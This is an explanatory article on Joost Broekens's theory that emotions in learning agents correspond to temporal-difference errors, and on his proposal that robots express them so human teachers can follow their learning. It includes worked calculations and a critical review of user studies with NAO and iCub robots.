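# Joost Broekens on emotion, transparency and trust in human-agent interaction

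## What Broekens means by emotion in an artificial agent

Joost Broekens is a computer scientist at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He works in affective computing, the study of machines that recognise, model or display emotion, and is particularly interested in robots that learn while people watch or teach them. He proposes that these robots should compute emotions from their own learning signal and show them. His proposal depends on a narrower account of emotion than the everyday one.

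Broekens took his doctorate at Leiden in 2007 with a thesis on affect and learning. He is now an associate professor there and heads a group on affective computing and human-robot interaction, according to Leiden University's page *Joost Broekens*. He was president of the Association for the Advancement of Affective Computing (AAAC), the main international organisation in his field, when he last edited his homepage, *Joost Broekens*, in October 2021. Gary McKeown is now president, according to AAAC's *Committees* page. Broekens also co-founded two companies, Daisys and Interactive Robotics, the second to let students learn with and from social robots. His public statements are mostly research articles and position papers, many of them co-authored, along with a handbook chapter, *Emotion* (2021). He has also given keynotes, appeared on Dutch radio and television, and recorded an episode of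 the podcast *Computers don't byte* on robots and emotion. He sets out his definitions and arguments in the papers, and they change somewhat from one paper to the next.

### Reinforcement learning and the TD error

In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent (a robot or a piece of software) learns by trial and error. Its actions bring rewards, which are positive or negative numbers, and it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. A reward reflects only the immediate result of an action. A step towards a charging station may bring no reward itself but lead to reward later, so the agent also learns values. The value Q(s,a) is its estimate of all the reward, now and later, that will follow if it takes action a in situation (or "state") s. Later rewards count for less in this estimate, according to a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

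An agent that always exploits, taking the action it currently rates best, might never discover that another is better. It also has to explore, trying actions to learn about them. An onlooker often cannot tell whether a wandering robot is exploring or exploiting, and Broekens wants emotional expression to solve this problem.

The agent corrects its values with a quantity that RL researchers call the temporal difference (TD) error. Broekens and Chetouani (2021), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, write it as follows for Q-learning, a standard RL algorithm:

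TD = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and max Q(s′,a′) is the value of the best action available there. Q(s,a) is the old estimate of what the action was worth, and the reward plus the discounted next value is the new estimate. The agent moves the old estimate towards the new one by a fraction α of the difference, called the learning rate.

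### What counts as an emotion

Broekens and Chetouani define an emotion as a valenced (positive or negative) reaction to a real or imagined event. The reaction modifies future action and is grounded in bodily sensation. A mood lasts longer than an emotion and has no particular object. An attitude, such as a settled dislike of dogs, is a belief with some feeling attached, and does not involve evaluating something that has just happened.

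*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) gives the fullest version of the definition: emotion is an assessment of whether things have just become better or worse. Imagined changes count, because a person who has just pictured winning the lottery is in a different state from a moment before. The definition excludes several states that many psychologists class as basic emotions. Surprise is excluded because novelty is neither good nor bad in itself. Rage and sexual drive are excluded because they are hard-wired responses to a threat or a need, and Broekens calls them "proto-emotions" for lack of a better term. Pain is unpleasant but is not an emotion either, because its meaning is fixed regardless of experience.

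He also tentatively suggests that mood might correspond to the current level of value, and emotion to changes in that level. A depressed person would then react weakly to sad events because their level of value could not fall much further.

### Joy, distress, hope and fear

Broekens's central claim is that all emotions are manifestations of temporal difference (TD) errors. He calls this the temporal difference reinforcement learning (TDRL) theory of emotion. In this theory, joy is a positive TD error and distress is a negative one. He warns that these words are labels for particular calculations and don't cover everything a psychologist would call "joy".

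Suppose a robot values an action at 2. It takes the action, receives no reward, and arrives in a state whose best action is worth 4. With γ = 0.9, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 4 − 2 = 1.6, which is joy of intensity 1.6. The error is positive, even without a reward, because the robot's prospects have improved. If the best action in the new state were worth only 1, the TD error would be 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, which is distress of intensity 1.1.

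The robot now learns from the good outcome. With a learning rate of 0.5, it raises the value of the action by half of 1.6, to 2.8. If the same thing happens again, joy is 3.6 − 2.8 = 0.8, and the time after that it is 0.4. This models habituation, in which people react less to a pleasure as they come to expect it. Broekens and Chetouani plot the same decline for a simulated agent learning its way through a ten-by-ten maze. Habituation also makes a bad outcome more distressing. Once the value has settled at 3.6, landing in the state worth 1 gives 0.9 − 3.6 = −2.7, more than twice the distress that the same outcome caused at the start.

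Hope is the anticipation of a positive TD error, and fear is the anticipation of a negative one. Both therefore require a model, which in RL means learned probabilities of which state follows which action. The agent can use these to simulate what may happen. Broekens gives an example from his own family. His six-year-old son climbs rocks without fear because he doesn't imagine slipping. Broekens's wife is frightened when she holds the boy firmly at the edge of a ravine, even though this is objectively safer, because she imagines a fall.

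Broekens earlier held a different view. In *A reinforcement learning model of joy, distress, hope and fear*, Broekens, Jacobs and Jonker (2015) treated a positive learned value of the current state, V(s), as hope and a negative one as fear. Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014) had used the same mapping in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*. Their formula for joy also multiplied the error by one minus the probability of the outcome, so a fully expected event gave no joy however good it was. The later theory drops that factor.

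V(s) does not fade, which is a problem if it is used to measure hope. The table continues the worked example, assuming that the action is the best one available and that the robot's model already predicts correctly where that action leads.

| Occasion | Value beforehand | Joy at the event | Hope beforehand, 2015 model | Hope beforehand, later theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 1.6 |
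| Second | 2.8 | 0.8 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3.2 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| After many | 3.6 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 |

In the 2015 model, the robot grows more hopeful as the outcome becomes routine, and stays that way. Broekens came to think this was wrong, because nobody hopes for or fears what they are completely used to. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2016) began the change in *Fear and hope emerge from anticipation in model-based reinforcement learning*, where they derived hope from the best simulated future and fear from the worst. In their simulations of an agent walking along a slippery cliff, fear rose when the edge was closer, when the agent simulated more possible futures, and when it assumed that its own choices would be more random.

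On this account, hope and fear persist when outcomes are uncertain. If the action led half the time to the state worth 4 and half the time to the state worth 1, its value would settle around 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. The good outcome would still bring a TD error of 1.35 and the bad one of −1.35, however long the robot had practised. Similarly, when the last number on a lottery ticket turns out wrong, the holder has to take back the joy already felt over the earlier ones. Broekens identifies that correction with disappointment, and the same correction after fear with relief.

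### How far the resemblance goes

The argument for the theory is that emotions and TD errors are alike in three ways. Both arise from a change that matters to the agent. They affect behaviour in similar ways, since emotions shift motivation and TD errors update the values the agent uses to pick its actions. Both also serve long-term survival and well-being.

The argument is weak when stated so generally. Many signals in an animal respond to change, steer behaviour and help it survive, including pain, which Broekens does not count as an emotion. The fit between emotion and TD error is also partly a result of his definition, which excludes surprise and rage, two states that a TD error would model badly. He concedes that the theory does not clearly explain reactions to music and humour. Anger and guilt are also a problem, because they require an agent to hold someone responsible for an outcome,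 which standard RL cannot do.

Someone who loses half of a one-million fortune has as much money as someone who has just won their first half-million, but the two feel opposite emotions. Broekens also cites a 1978 study in which lottery winners were no happier a year later. Neither reward nor value can explain these cases, because both would assign the same number to the same circumstances. A temporal difference (TD) error can explain them because it measures the difference between what happened and what the agent expected. This is good evidence against using reward or value as the model of joy. It is much weaker evidence for preferring the TD error to the several other theories in psychology that tie feeling to the gap between outcome and expectation.

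Broekens also cites evidence from the brain. Studies of both emotion and reward learning implicate the prefrontal cortex, the amygdala and the basal ganglia, but these are large structures with many functions. Broekens and Chetouani add that the activity of dopamine, a chemical messenger, correlates with both TD errors and euphoria. These correlations do not show that TD errors and euphoria are the same thing.

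In simulations, Jacobs and colleagues let an agent collect rewards in a maze. They found that joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants, that joy habituated, and that fear died away with new learning. They could not confirm a further prediction, that lowered expectations would reduce hope and make joy or distress more intense. Tests of this kind are easier to pass than they look. The model with V(s) reproduced the extinction of fear, yet Broekens has since abandoned its account of fear. A harder test, which he lists as future work, would be to match the intensities that people report in experiments. He adds that human adults make poor subjects for it, because habit and self-control dampen what they feel. That leaves animals and young children, who cannot easily report their feelings.

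Broekens and Chetouani write at one point that the theory "proposes to redefine emotion as TD error assessment", and it is easier to defend as a redefinition than as a claim about what emotion is. A definition has to be useful, and this one is useful for a robot that computes TD errors at every step, because it gives an engineer a signed number to work with and a reason for each change in it. Resemblance alone cannot establish whether human joy is a TD error.

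### The contrast with appraisal theories

Most computer models of emotion start from appraisal theory, a family of psychological theories in which people use their beliefs and goals to judge what an event means for them, and emotion results from that judgement. For example, a traveller who wants to be home is distressed to learn that the flight has been cancelled, because she recognises that this conflicts with her goal. In the version by the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, joy arises when a desired state becomes certain, while hope and fear concern states that are only possible. Klaus Scherer instead describes a sequence of checks on whether the event is new and relevant, whether it helps or hinders, and whether the person can cope with it.

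Broekens regards his theory as compatible with Reisenzein's and Scherer's. He matches Reisenzein's desirability to the TD error, and likelihood to the probabilities in the agent's model. He also matches Scherer's check on whether an event helps or hinders a person's goals to the TD error. The traveller's distress is then a drop in expected value, which requires no explicit reasoning about airlines. He admits that some of these mappings may be wrong, and he leaves out appraisals of responsibility and social norms, for which his theory has no counterpart.

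To use an appraisal model, a designer has to add a reasoning process that compares events with goals, separate from the learning algorithm. Other designs link emotions directly to sensations, so that bumping into a wall produces frustration, or derive them from simulated bodily needs such as hunger. Broekens and Chetouani prefer reward and value because a learning robot already has them. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017), a survey by Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, points out that a current bodily need is not enough to model hope, which involves anticipating the future. Broekens still works with appraisal, too. He helped build GAMYGDALA, an appraisal-based emotion engine for computer game characters, and in 2024 he co-wrote a paper that combines appraisal with RL in a single model.

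### Modelling, expressing and feeling

A robot that computes joy is not necessarily happy, because modelling an emotion or expressing it does not by itself mean feeling it. A program models an emotion by attaching a label and an intensity to its TD error. A robot expresses one with its face, posture or voice. It can also compute an emotion without showing it. In *The Role of Simulated Emotions in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 experiment by Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens, the robot expressed an emotion only when the TD error was larger than 0.2 in either direction. A toy can smile from a script without computing any emotion.

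Broekens has consistently distinguished simulating emotions from feeling them. In 2018 he wrote that machines using reinforcement learning simulate emotions, but that this is not the same as having them, just as a weather simulation does not create rain. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens repeat the point in their ethics statement: "robots do not feel anything in the sense that biological agents do."

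The comparison with rain is weaker than it sounds, because a weather program contains no water, but a learning robot contains real TD errors that change what it does next. If an emotion were only a TD error at work, the robot would have emotions. Broekens avoids this conclusion by also requiring a body with needs to regulate and an experience of being better or worse off. His 2018 definition refers to "valenced experiences". The two robot papers use "valenced reaction" and "valenced appraisals" instead, which makes the definition easier to apply to machines because it omits the word "experiences", which had excluded them.

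Broekens is more willing to attribute emotion to animals than to machines. He argues that any naturally evolved species that can learn from delayed rewards and punishments must have at least a rudimentary form of joy and distress, and he would count play and parental care among the signs. A robot can also learn from delayed rewards, so only the words "naturally evolved" exclude it, and Broekens does not say which part of biology makes the difference. He does qualify his denial of machine experience with "at least at this point".

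## Why he thinks a learning robot should show emotion

Broekens made his fullest case for emotional robots in a position paper with Mohamed Chetouani, a robotics researcher at Sorbonne University, published online in 2019 and in print in 2021. They argue that robots will have to learn new tasks around people, and that the people who watch or teach them need to know how the learning is going. Behaviour alone does not show this, but humans and other animals readily read emotion as a sign of what is going on inside another creature. A robot can compute simulated emotions from its temporal difference (TD) errors, which track its learning, so they conclude that it should express those emotions.

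### What an onlooker can see

Designers cannot program a household robot in advance for every home and task, so Broekens and Chetouani expect it to learn in the home, often from owners with no technical training. These owners give sparse and unreliable feedback. They also react to what the robot is doing, so an owner who misreads the robot will teach it badly. This argument applies only to robots that keep learning after delivery. A manufacturer could train a robot in simulation and sell it with its skills fixed, and the owner would then have no learning to follow.

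A teacher's main difficulty is telling whether a robot is exploring or exploiting a bad model. If the robot takes a poor route to try it out, it may already have a better one stored and needs no correction. It does need correction if it takes that route because it wrongly rates the route best. Broekens and Chetouani conclude that the difference "is not observable".

That claim is too strong for learning in general. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, including Broekens, showed 34 people videos of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. The viewers' estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over time and reflected which robot was ahead at each stage. These viewers had an advantage over a robot's owner, though, because the researchers had explained RL to them and told them what earned reward.

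Even so, some of them wrote comments such as "The robot is not learning here at all". Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) re-examined the answers in *Grounding Insight* and found that people often mistook exploration for randomness or a failure to learn. They also simulated the cleaning robot and saw large changes in its values during the first 2,400 steps, before its rewards visibly improved. Onlookers can therefore follow broad progress but miss learning that has not yet changed behaviour. But exploration does not always look like failure, since Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, found that people saw a robot that strayed from its task as curious.

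### Why emotion, and not gaze or words

Broekens and Chetouani take their model from child development. A toddler's expression helps a parent understand how the child is getting on, and the child learns from the parent's expression whether what just happened was good or bad. They add that emotional expression works across languages and even species, which would suit users who are very young or have no technical skills.

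Psychologists disagree about how many facial expressions people recognise across cultures. Broekens acknowledges this in a footnote to his 2018 paper, but he considers joy and sadness safe because people and other mammals recognise them when face, voice and movement all contribute. These emotions may be harder to recognise in robots. *How Age Influences the Interpretation of Emotional Body Language in Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes an experiment by McColl and Nejat in which people judged eight emotions from the body language of a life-sized robot and a human actor. They recognised elated joy well, but happiness was the emotion they recognised least in both the robot and the actor. This matters for a robot whose joy fades as it learns, because much of the joy it shows will be mild.

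Simpler signals might also work. Broekens and Chetouani describe an earlier learning agent that looked at an object before acting on it, so the teacher could see what was coming and step in. They reply only that most research on transparency relies on explicit signals like this and leaves emotion out. That identifies a gap but gives no reason to think emotion would work better.

Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues (2020) tested their own proposal in *Towards Transparency of TD-RL Robotic Systems with a Human Teacher*, in which 23 people taught the humanoid robot iCub to point at balls in the right order. In one session the robot only pointed, while in the other it also looked at the chosen ball first, hesitated when it was uncertain, and made facial expressions based on its TD error. People gave feedback earlier in the session with these cues, starting when the robot moved its eyes, and the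 researchers concluded that the gaze "was enough to understand the robot's intentions".

Gaze shows what the robot will do next, while joy or distress shows whether the last result was better or worse than expected. Neither shows that the robot is exploring, but a spoken sentence such as "I am still getting to know this room" would. Broekens and Chetouani do not compare emotion with plain speech. The best reason to prefer emotion to speech is that a face can change continuously without interrupting anyone, and that a small child can follow it.

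They also cite an experiment in which people preferred an expressive robot that made a mistake and tried to correct it over a more efficient robot that did not communicate. This shows that people like expressive robots, but not that they understand them.

### Four sources of simulated emotion

A scripted smile would make a robot likeable but reveal nothing about its learning, so Broekens and Chetouani ask where a robot's emotions should come from. They consider the four sources in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, a survey of 52 papers: bodily needs, appraisal, hard-wired reactions to sensations, and reward and value. They choose reward and value because the basic learning method already includes them. The other sources would also show a teacher less about the robot's learning. Distress about a low battery would show only that the battery is low, and a robot hard-wired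 to show frustration at collisions would react to its hundredth just as it did to its first, whatever it had learned in between.

Some RL methods adjust the robot's behaviour directly without estimating values, so they produce no TD error for the robot to express. Broekens and Chetouani restrict their proposal to methods that do estimate values. This restriction matters because, according to the survey, the direct methods have shown promise on physical robots.

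The distinction between appraisal and value has also become less sharp. In *Modeling Cognitive-Affective Processes with Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Broekens and Jokinen (2023) computed several appraisals from the learning process itself. For example, they used the size of the TD error to measure how much an event matters to the agent's goal, and its sign and size to measure whether the event helps. A designer can therefore use appraisal without building a separate reasoning system.

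### The robot in the bedroom

Broekens and Chetouani illustrate the proposal with a story about a new household robot that is learning to fetch and carry. Its owner sees it wandering around the bedroom, assumes it is lost, and leads it back to the living room. The robot returns to the bedroom and wanders again. The dealer explains that the robot is exploring and that this is normal. The owner still doesn't know how long the exploration will last, or whether the robot will be exploring or lost next time.

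They then retell the story with a robot that expresses emotion. It looks joyful as it wanders, so the owner assumes it is learning something useful. It shows distress when the owner steers it away, and fear when the owner persists. Left alone, it goes back to the bedroom and looks happy. When the owner asks for a drink, it shows hope and sets off, and the owner decides the robot was never lost.

A third version gives the calculations behind these expressions. The robot starts in a curiosity mode that rewards it for reducing its uncertainty about its surroundings. It already knows the living room, so the bedroom offers more to learn and produces positive TD errors. When the robot is pushed away, it gains less new information than it predicted, which produces the distress. It then predicts more such losses, which produces the fear. The request for a drink switches the robot to a task mode.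 It now predicts a 50 per cent chance of a large reward, which it expresses as hope.

The robot shows joy in the bedroom only because of the curiosity reward. Suppose it earns reward only for delivering drinks, and all its values are still zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, a step across the bedroom gives a TD error of 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so the robot shows no joy, however much it is learning about the room. If the designer also deducts 0.1 for every step to discourage dawdling, the error is −0.1. The robot then shows mild distress as it explores, and an owner who saw that would lead it back to the living room.

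Suppose the robot also gets a curiosity reward of 1 for inspecting an unfamiliar corner. The first visit gives an error of 1, which is joy, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of going there rises to 0.5. If the robot has learned the corner so well by the second visit that inspecting it earns only 0.2, the error is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and the robot shows distress.

This weakens the claim that emotion derived from reward and value needs nothing extra. Someone has to design the curiosity reward, and the survey groups such rewards with appraisal, one of the sources that Broekens and Chetouani set aside. The owner also cannot tell which mode the robot is in, so the same happy face could mean that the room is becoming familiar or that a drink is within reach.

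Joy alone also doesn't separate exploration from a bad model. A robot with a bad model shows joy too, whenever a result beats its mistaken expectation. If it has settled into a poor habit, its TD errors are close to zero and its face is as blank as that of a robot that has mastered the task. *Grounding Insight* offers a partial solution in which the teacher reads the signal together with the behaviour. When the signal is weak, the teacher can stop teaching if the robot is doing what the teacher wants, and should step in if it isn't.

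### Labels, intensity and timing

Broekens and Chetouani propose showing joy as a joyful face, distress as sadness, fear as fear, and hope as positive surprise. They concede that these may be the wrong choices. Joy may not be the best way to show that learning is going well, they say, and frustration might suit a long run of negative TD errors better than distress.

Showing frustration would take more than relabelling the robot's distress. If a robot expects a reward of 2 for grasping a cup and repeatedly gets nothing, its prediction errors with a learning rate of 0.5 are −2, −1 and −0.5. Its distress shrinks as it comes to expect failure, whereas a person would expect frustration to grow. To show frustration, the robot would need some running total of its failures.

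A TD error also cannot determine which negative emotion fits. Zhang and colleagues separate rage from despair by "power". The same sudden setback produces rage when the agent has useful choices and despair when it has none. They compute power as the average value of the available actions minus the lowest, so two actions worth 3 and 1 give a power of 2 − 1 = 1, and a single action gives 0.

Broekens has since co-authored a paper that makes a broader criticism. *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect* (Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues, 2026) says that researchers often label numerical error signals as emotions without psychological grounding, and it cites his 2018 theory as an example. In the paper's own model, positive feeling depends on reaching a goal and on how much the goal matters. A robot built on this model would be pleased with every successful delivery, while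 one that expressed TD errors would gradually stop reacting.

Intensity has no settled mapping to expression either. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, every TD error also grows tenfold, although the robot learns nothing more. In unpublished work, Broekens dealt with this by rescaling the errors before showing them on a simple cartoon face. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens later used a cut-off of 0.2, which is another possible mapping. Timing is just as unsettled, because a TD error lasts for a single step, while a natural expression builds up, holds and fades.

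*Grounding Insight* proposes one answer to the timing problem. It replaces joy and distress with a single signal called Insight, meant to resemble an "aha" moment. Insight is the average size of the last five TD errors, regardless of sign. Errors of 1.6, 0, 0, 0 and −1.1 give 2.7 ÷ 5 = 0.54, a steady signal instead of two brief ones that a teacher might miss. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens drop the sign because they think a teacher needs to know how much the robot is learning, and a bad surprise can teach it as much as a good one. They chose five steps by hand for a small grid, and have not yet tested the signal on teachers. In their simulation, however, Insight was by far the strongest when the cleaning robot broke a vase, so a robot that displayed it as delight in discovery would look happiest when it broke the vase.

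When the position paper appeared, researchers also lacked tasks that could show whether expressing emotion helped. Most studies measured whether emotion made the agent learn better. Broekens and Chetouani suggest measuring how natural the learning seems, how controllable and adaptive people find the robot, and whether they want to keep using it. A robot could do well on all of these measures while its owner misunderstood it. A more direct test would ask people whether the robot in the bedroom is exploring or lost, and count the correct answers.

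### Reading the user's emotions

In the second half of the proposal, the robot detects its user's emotion, checks that the emotion concerns the task (a frown may be about a difficult email), and turns it into a learning signal. Anger or frustration directed at the robot becomes a negative TD error. In Broekens's theory, anger is a way to make others change their behaviour without attacking them, and their guilt confirms that they have taken in the message. Encouragement becomes hope communicated by the user, a signal for the robot to continue with what it is planning.

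Treating anger as a TD error is different from treating it as a punishment, or negative reward. Suppose a robot values an action at 2.8, normally receives no reward for it, and arrives in a state worth 4, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.5. If the user's anger counts as a reward of −1, the TD error is −1 + 3.6 − 2.8 = −0.2, and the action's value falls only to 2.7. If the anger counts as a TD error of −1, the value falls to 2.3. The second reading makes sense if an angry person has already compared the result with what they wanted. However, they compared it with their own expectations, not the robot's, and Broekens and Chetouani do not specify how large an error a given frown should produce.

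Encouragement is harder to use. The robot may be considering several plans, and the user can only encourage the one they believe it is following. If they misread the robot, their encouragement will strengthen the wrong plan, so this half of the proposal depends on the first half working. The survey also left open whether emotion is a viable channel for human feedback, although Broekens had shown in 2007 that users' emotional feedback could speed up learning in a simple grid world.

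### A standard for robots, but not for people

Broekens and Chetouani want all learning robots to simulate and express emotion in the same way, so that someone who has learned to read one robot can read another. Their model is OCC, a widely used appraisal scheme named after the psychologists Ortony, Clore and Collins. The field was far from any such standard, since the survey had found many different emotion models and researchers rarely combined or replicated one another's work.

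By contrast, they want the robot to adapt its interpretation of emotion to each user. When a learner keeps failing, some people show frustration and others offer encouragement. A robot with one fixed interpretation would learn different lessons from two teachers who meant the same thing. It could instead start with the TD-based interpretation and then adjust to each person. Treating the two differently is reasonable because designers can decide how robots behave but not how users do.

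It does assume that people read a robot's expressions in much the same way, and they may not. In *Teaching Robots to Span the Space of Functional Expressive Motion* (2022), participants taught a robot to move expressively by labelling its movements with emotions for about half an hour. Two of them associated anger with more speed, jumping and arm movement than a third did. The method gives each user a robot that moves in a way they find natural, but it gives up the consistency that Broekens and Chetouani want. People could learn a common standard, as they learn traffic signals, but an expression they have to learn loses some of its advantage over a status light. A shared standard for expression also wouldn't make the robots' rewards the same, so two robots with identical faces would still react differently to the same bedroom if only one of them earned reward for curiosity.

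## Whether emotional expression helps people understand the agent

A shared way of showing emotion is worth having only if people understand an expressive robot better than an inexpressive one. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens tested whether they do in 2023 by having 61 adults each teach three colours to NAO, a small humanoid robot.

### Teaching a robot three colours

The robot asked what colour its eyes should be. The teacher named red, green or blue, the robot chose a colour, and the teacher told it whether the choice was right. The researchers hard-wired the reward so that a misheard answer could not disrupt the robot's learning.

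Twenty people taught a robot without emotions, which replied with words like "Okay" and "Thank you". Another 20 taught a robot that showed joy, distress, hope and fear through poses and phrases such as "Hooray" and "O bother". For the remaining 21, the robot also said what caused its hope or fear, for instance that it was hoping for green.

The robot expressed joy or distress immediately after an attempt. For hope and fear, it predicted a temporal difference (TD) error for each of the three commands the teacher might give next, then expressed the error with the largest absolute value. With predicted errors of 0.5 for red, −0.8 for green and 0 for blue, it would show fear, and the third group's robot would add that green was the reason.

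The emotions did not change the learning or the teaching. The three groups needed similar numbers of attempts. Teachers were about as likely in one group as in another to switch colours after a mistake, or to waste a turn on a colour the robot already knew.

The teachers also filled in two questionnaires about the robot. In the table, alpha measures how closely answers to the questions within a scale agree, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. The p value is the probability of differences at least this large if the three robots made the same impression.

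| Scale | Alpha | p |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | .628 | .037 |
| Animacy (seeming alive) | .637 | .052 |
| Attractiveness | .876 | .127 |
| Anthropomorphism | .791 | .223 |
| Likeability | .847 | .238 |
| Stimulation | .733 | .366 |
| Efficiency | .661 | .512 |
| Perceived intelligence | .623 | .974 |
| Perspicuity (clarity) | .291 | dropped |
| Dependability | .494 | dropped |

After correction for multiple comparisons, the robots differed significantly only in novelty, with the emotional robot scoring 3.69 out of 5 and the emotionless one 3.24. Even this difference may be due to chance, because the robot that also explained its emotions was not rated reliably more novel than the emotionless one, and a combined test on each questionnaire showed no significant effect.

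The two dropped scales, clarity and dependability, matter most here because they are the closest to understanding and trust, respectively. Even reliable clarity scores would have shown only how clear the robot seemed, and a teacher can misread a robot that seems clear. The experiment therefore did not measure understanding or trust directly.

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens conclude that in simple tasks such emotions "do not help nor hurt", but a sample of 61 people is too small to establish this. With 20 people in each of two groups, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The study could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

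### What a better test would need

Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens blame the task, which they had designed carefully but now consider unsuitable. Teachers could easily keep track of three colours without help. The emotions also gave them no reason to teach differently, since a teacher still had to teach green to a robot that expressed fear of it. Because the teacher chose every colour, the robot never did anything on its own that required someone to step in.

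They therefore want a task too complex for the teacher to oversee easily, emotions from which the teacher can tell how to change the robot's behavior, and a robot with some autonomy. For example, a robot might show hope as it heads for a reward that isn't there, and the teacher could stop it. They suggest counting such constructive interventions.

Asking for a harder task is reasonable, because teachers can't learn from a signal what they already know. But the authors set these conditions after seeing the result, and they give no measure of complexity, so anyone could excuse another failure by calling that task too simple as well. Researchers could make the hypothesis testable by establishing beforehand that the task is complex enough. For instance, they could first show that people who teach an emotionless robot often misjudge whether it is exploring, and only then add emotion.

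Requiring emotions to be useful creates a different problem. If fear is the only warning that a robot is about to fall down the stairs, teachers will learn to use it, but they would also learn to use a red light. To test whether emotion itself helps, researchers need a comparison robot that shows the same TD error with a light or a bar. Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens did not include one, nor did the other researchers who have tested emotional robots as learners.

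### Gaze, movement and faces

The best results for expressive learners come from the humanoid robot iCub. In a 2020 experiment by Matarese, Sciutti and colleagues, people gave their joystick feedback earlier when iCub looked at a ball before pointing to it. They also rated the expressive version as more humanlike, more alive, more likeable and more able to feel pleasure and joy. These ratings don't measure whether people understood the robot's learning. The earlier feedback is better evidence of understanding, but it shows only that people knew which ball iCub would point to.

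As a side effect, the hesitant movements led people to give negative feedback while the robot's hand hovered, before it had chosen anything. They gave very little when the choice turned out to be right and more when it was wrong. A robot that counted this feedback as reward would partly be learning from reactions to its own hesitation.

In the 2021 journal article *Toward Robots' Behavioral Transparency of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Matarese, Sciutti and Rea report that teachers understood the iCub robot's learning better when it responded expressively. This is the clearest support for Broekens's hypothesis so far. However, movement revealed the robot's internal state better than facial expressions did, and gaze was a good indicator of its next action. Movements meant to show uncertainty sometimes made people misidentify the action the robot was taking.

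This supports expressive behaviour more than emotional faces. Broekens's idea of expression includes posture and movement, so a hesitant arm movement could count as emotional expression, but looking at a ball before pointing at it does not express an emotion. The faces may have failed because they were ambiguous. *Transparent Interactive Reinforcement Learning using Emotional Behaviours* (Angelopoulos, Rossi and colleagues, 2022) reports that people took iCub's facial expressions as reactions to their feedback, although the expressions also reflected the learning process.

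Angelopoulos and colleagues had a humanoid robot guess a secret code of two coloured balls, as in the board game Mastermind, and learn from ratings between −3 and 3. For 14 people, the robot showed joy or sadness only in response to the rating. For another 14, it also showed hope or fear as it pointed, to express how certain it was. Because all 28 people saw a robot that showed emotion, the experiment could not show whether showing emotion is better than showing none.

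About three-quarters of the people who saw the extra emotions believed that the robot had learned from them, compared with half of the others (p = .18). More of them also thought it knew what to do next (78 against 64 per cent, p = .65), and it met their expectations somewhat better (3.9 against 3.3 out of 5, p = .07). None of these differences is statistically significant. Angelopoulos and colleagues nonetheless conclude that they observed a gain in transparency.

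Believing that a robot has learned is also different from understanding the robot. This robot did learn, so the belief was correct, but people might have believed the same of a lively robot that learned nothing. The more expressive robot also received higher ratings, averaging 0.93 against 0.09 (p = .07), which the researchers attribute to empathy. Such generosity may be a drawback when a robot learns from ratings, because a high score for a wrong guess teaches it the wrong thing.

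The experiment is also a poor test of Broekens's theory, because its definitions of hope and fear bear almost no relation to his. The robot showed hope when a value changed by no more than 10 per cent, and fear when it changed by more. If a pleasant surprise raised the value of an action from 2 to 3, this would be joy in Broekens's theory, but the robot would show fear because the value had changed by 50 per cent. The robot would also show more and more hope as it mastered the task, whereas in Broekens's theory hope fades once the outcome is certain.

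The robot's gestures came from *Evaluation of a Humanoid Robot's Emotional Gestures for Transparent Interaction* (Rossi, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2021), in which 28 people rated a robot's colours, icons, movements and gestures online. Angelopoulos and colleagues cite this study as having validated each behaviour, while Lycklama à Nijeholt and Broekens call it inconclusive about transparency. Both descriptions may be right, since people can recognise a sad gesture without knowing what it means for the robot's learning.

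### Giving an emotion as a reason

An agent can also explain what it has done by putting an emotion into words. Broekens worked on this with Frank Kaptein, whose doctorate at Delft he co-supervised. In *The Role of Emotion in Self-Explanations by Cognitive Agents*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2018) argue that simulated emotion helps an agent explain itself in three ways. The agent can explain the emotion, use emotion words in other explanations, or use the emotion to decide which of its many beliefs and desires to mention. If a health robot's strongest emotion is fear that a child's blood sugar is low, the belief that it is low is probably the one to cite. A companion paper, *Self-explanations of a cognitive agent by citing goals and emotions*, presents an agent that explains its behaviour in this way.

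These emotions come from appraisal rather than TD errors, so the work tests whether emotion is useful in an explanation, but not whether people can read a learning signal.

Kaptein and Broekens had already compared explanations without emotion in 2017, with 19 children at a diabetes camp and 19 of their parents. A NAO robot described nine actions and explained each with either a belief or a goal. For example, it advised a child with low blood sugar to take dextrose because he didn't yet know how to correct it (a belief) or because the robot wanted to teach him (a goal). The children said the goal helped them understand better in a median of 67 per cent of cases, and the adults in 78 per cent. An emotional explanation should therefore be judged against a short statement of the robot's goal, which people already find helpful.

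People do use emotion when they explain a robot's behaviour themselves. *Explaining Robot Behaviour* (Kaptein, 2020) describes an experiment in which people watched videos of a robot or a human actor coping with a distressing situation, then explained the behaviour in their own words. They mentioned emotions only slightly less often for the robot than for the human. Kaptein and his co-authors chose distressing scenes because people were most likely to mention emotion there. The result shows that people are willing to explain a robot's behaviour through emotion, but not that they would do so in a less distressing situation, such as a robot wandering around a bedroom.

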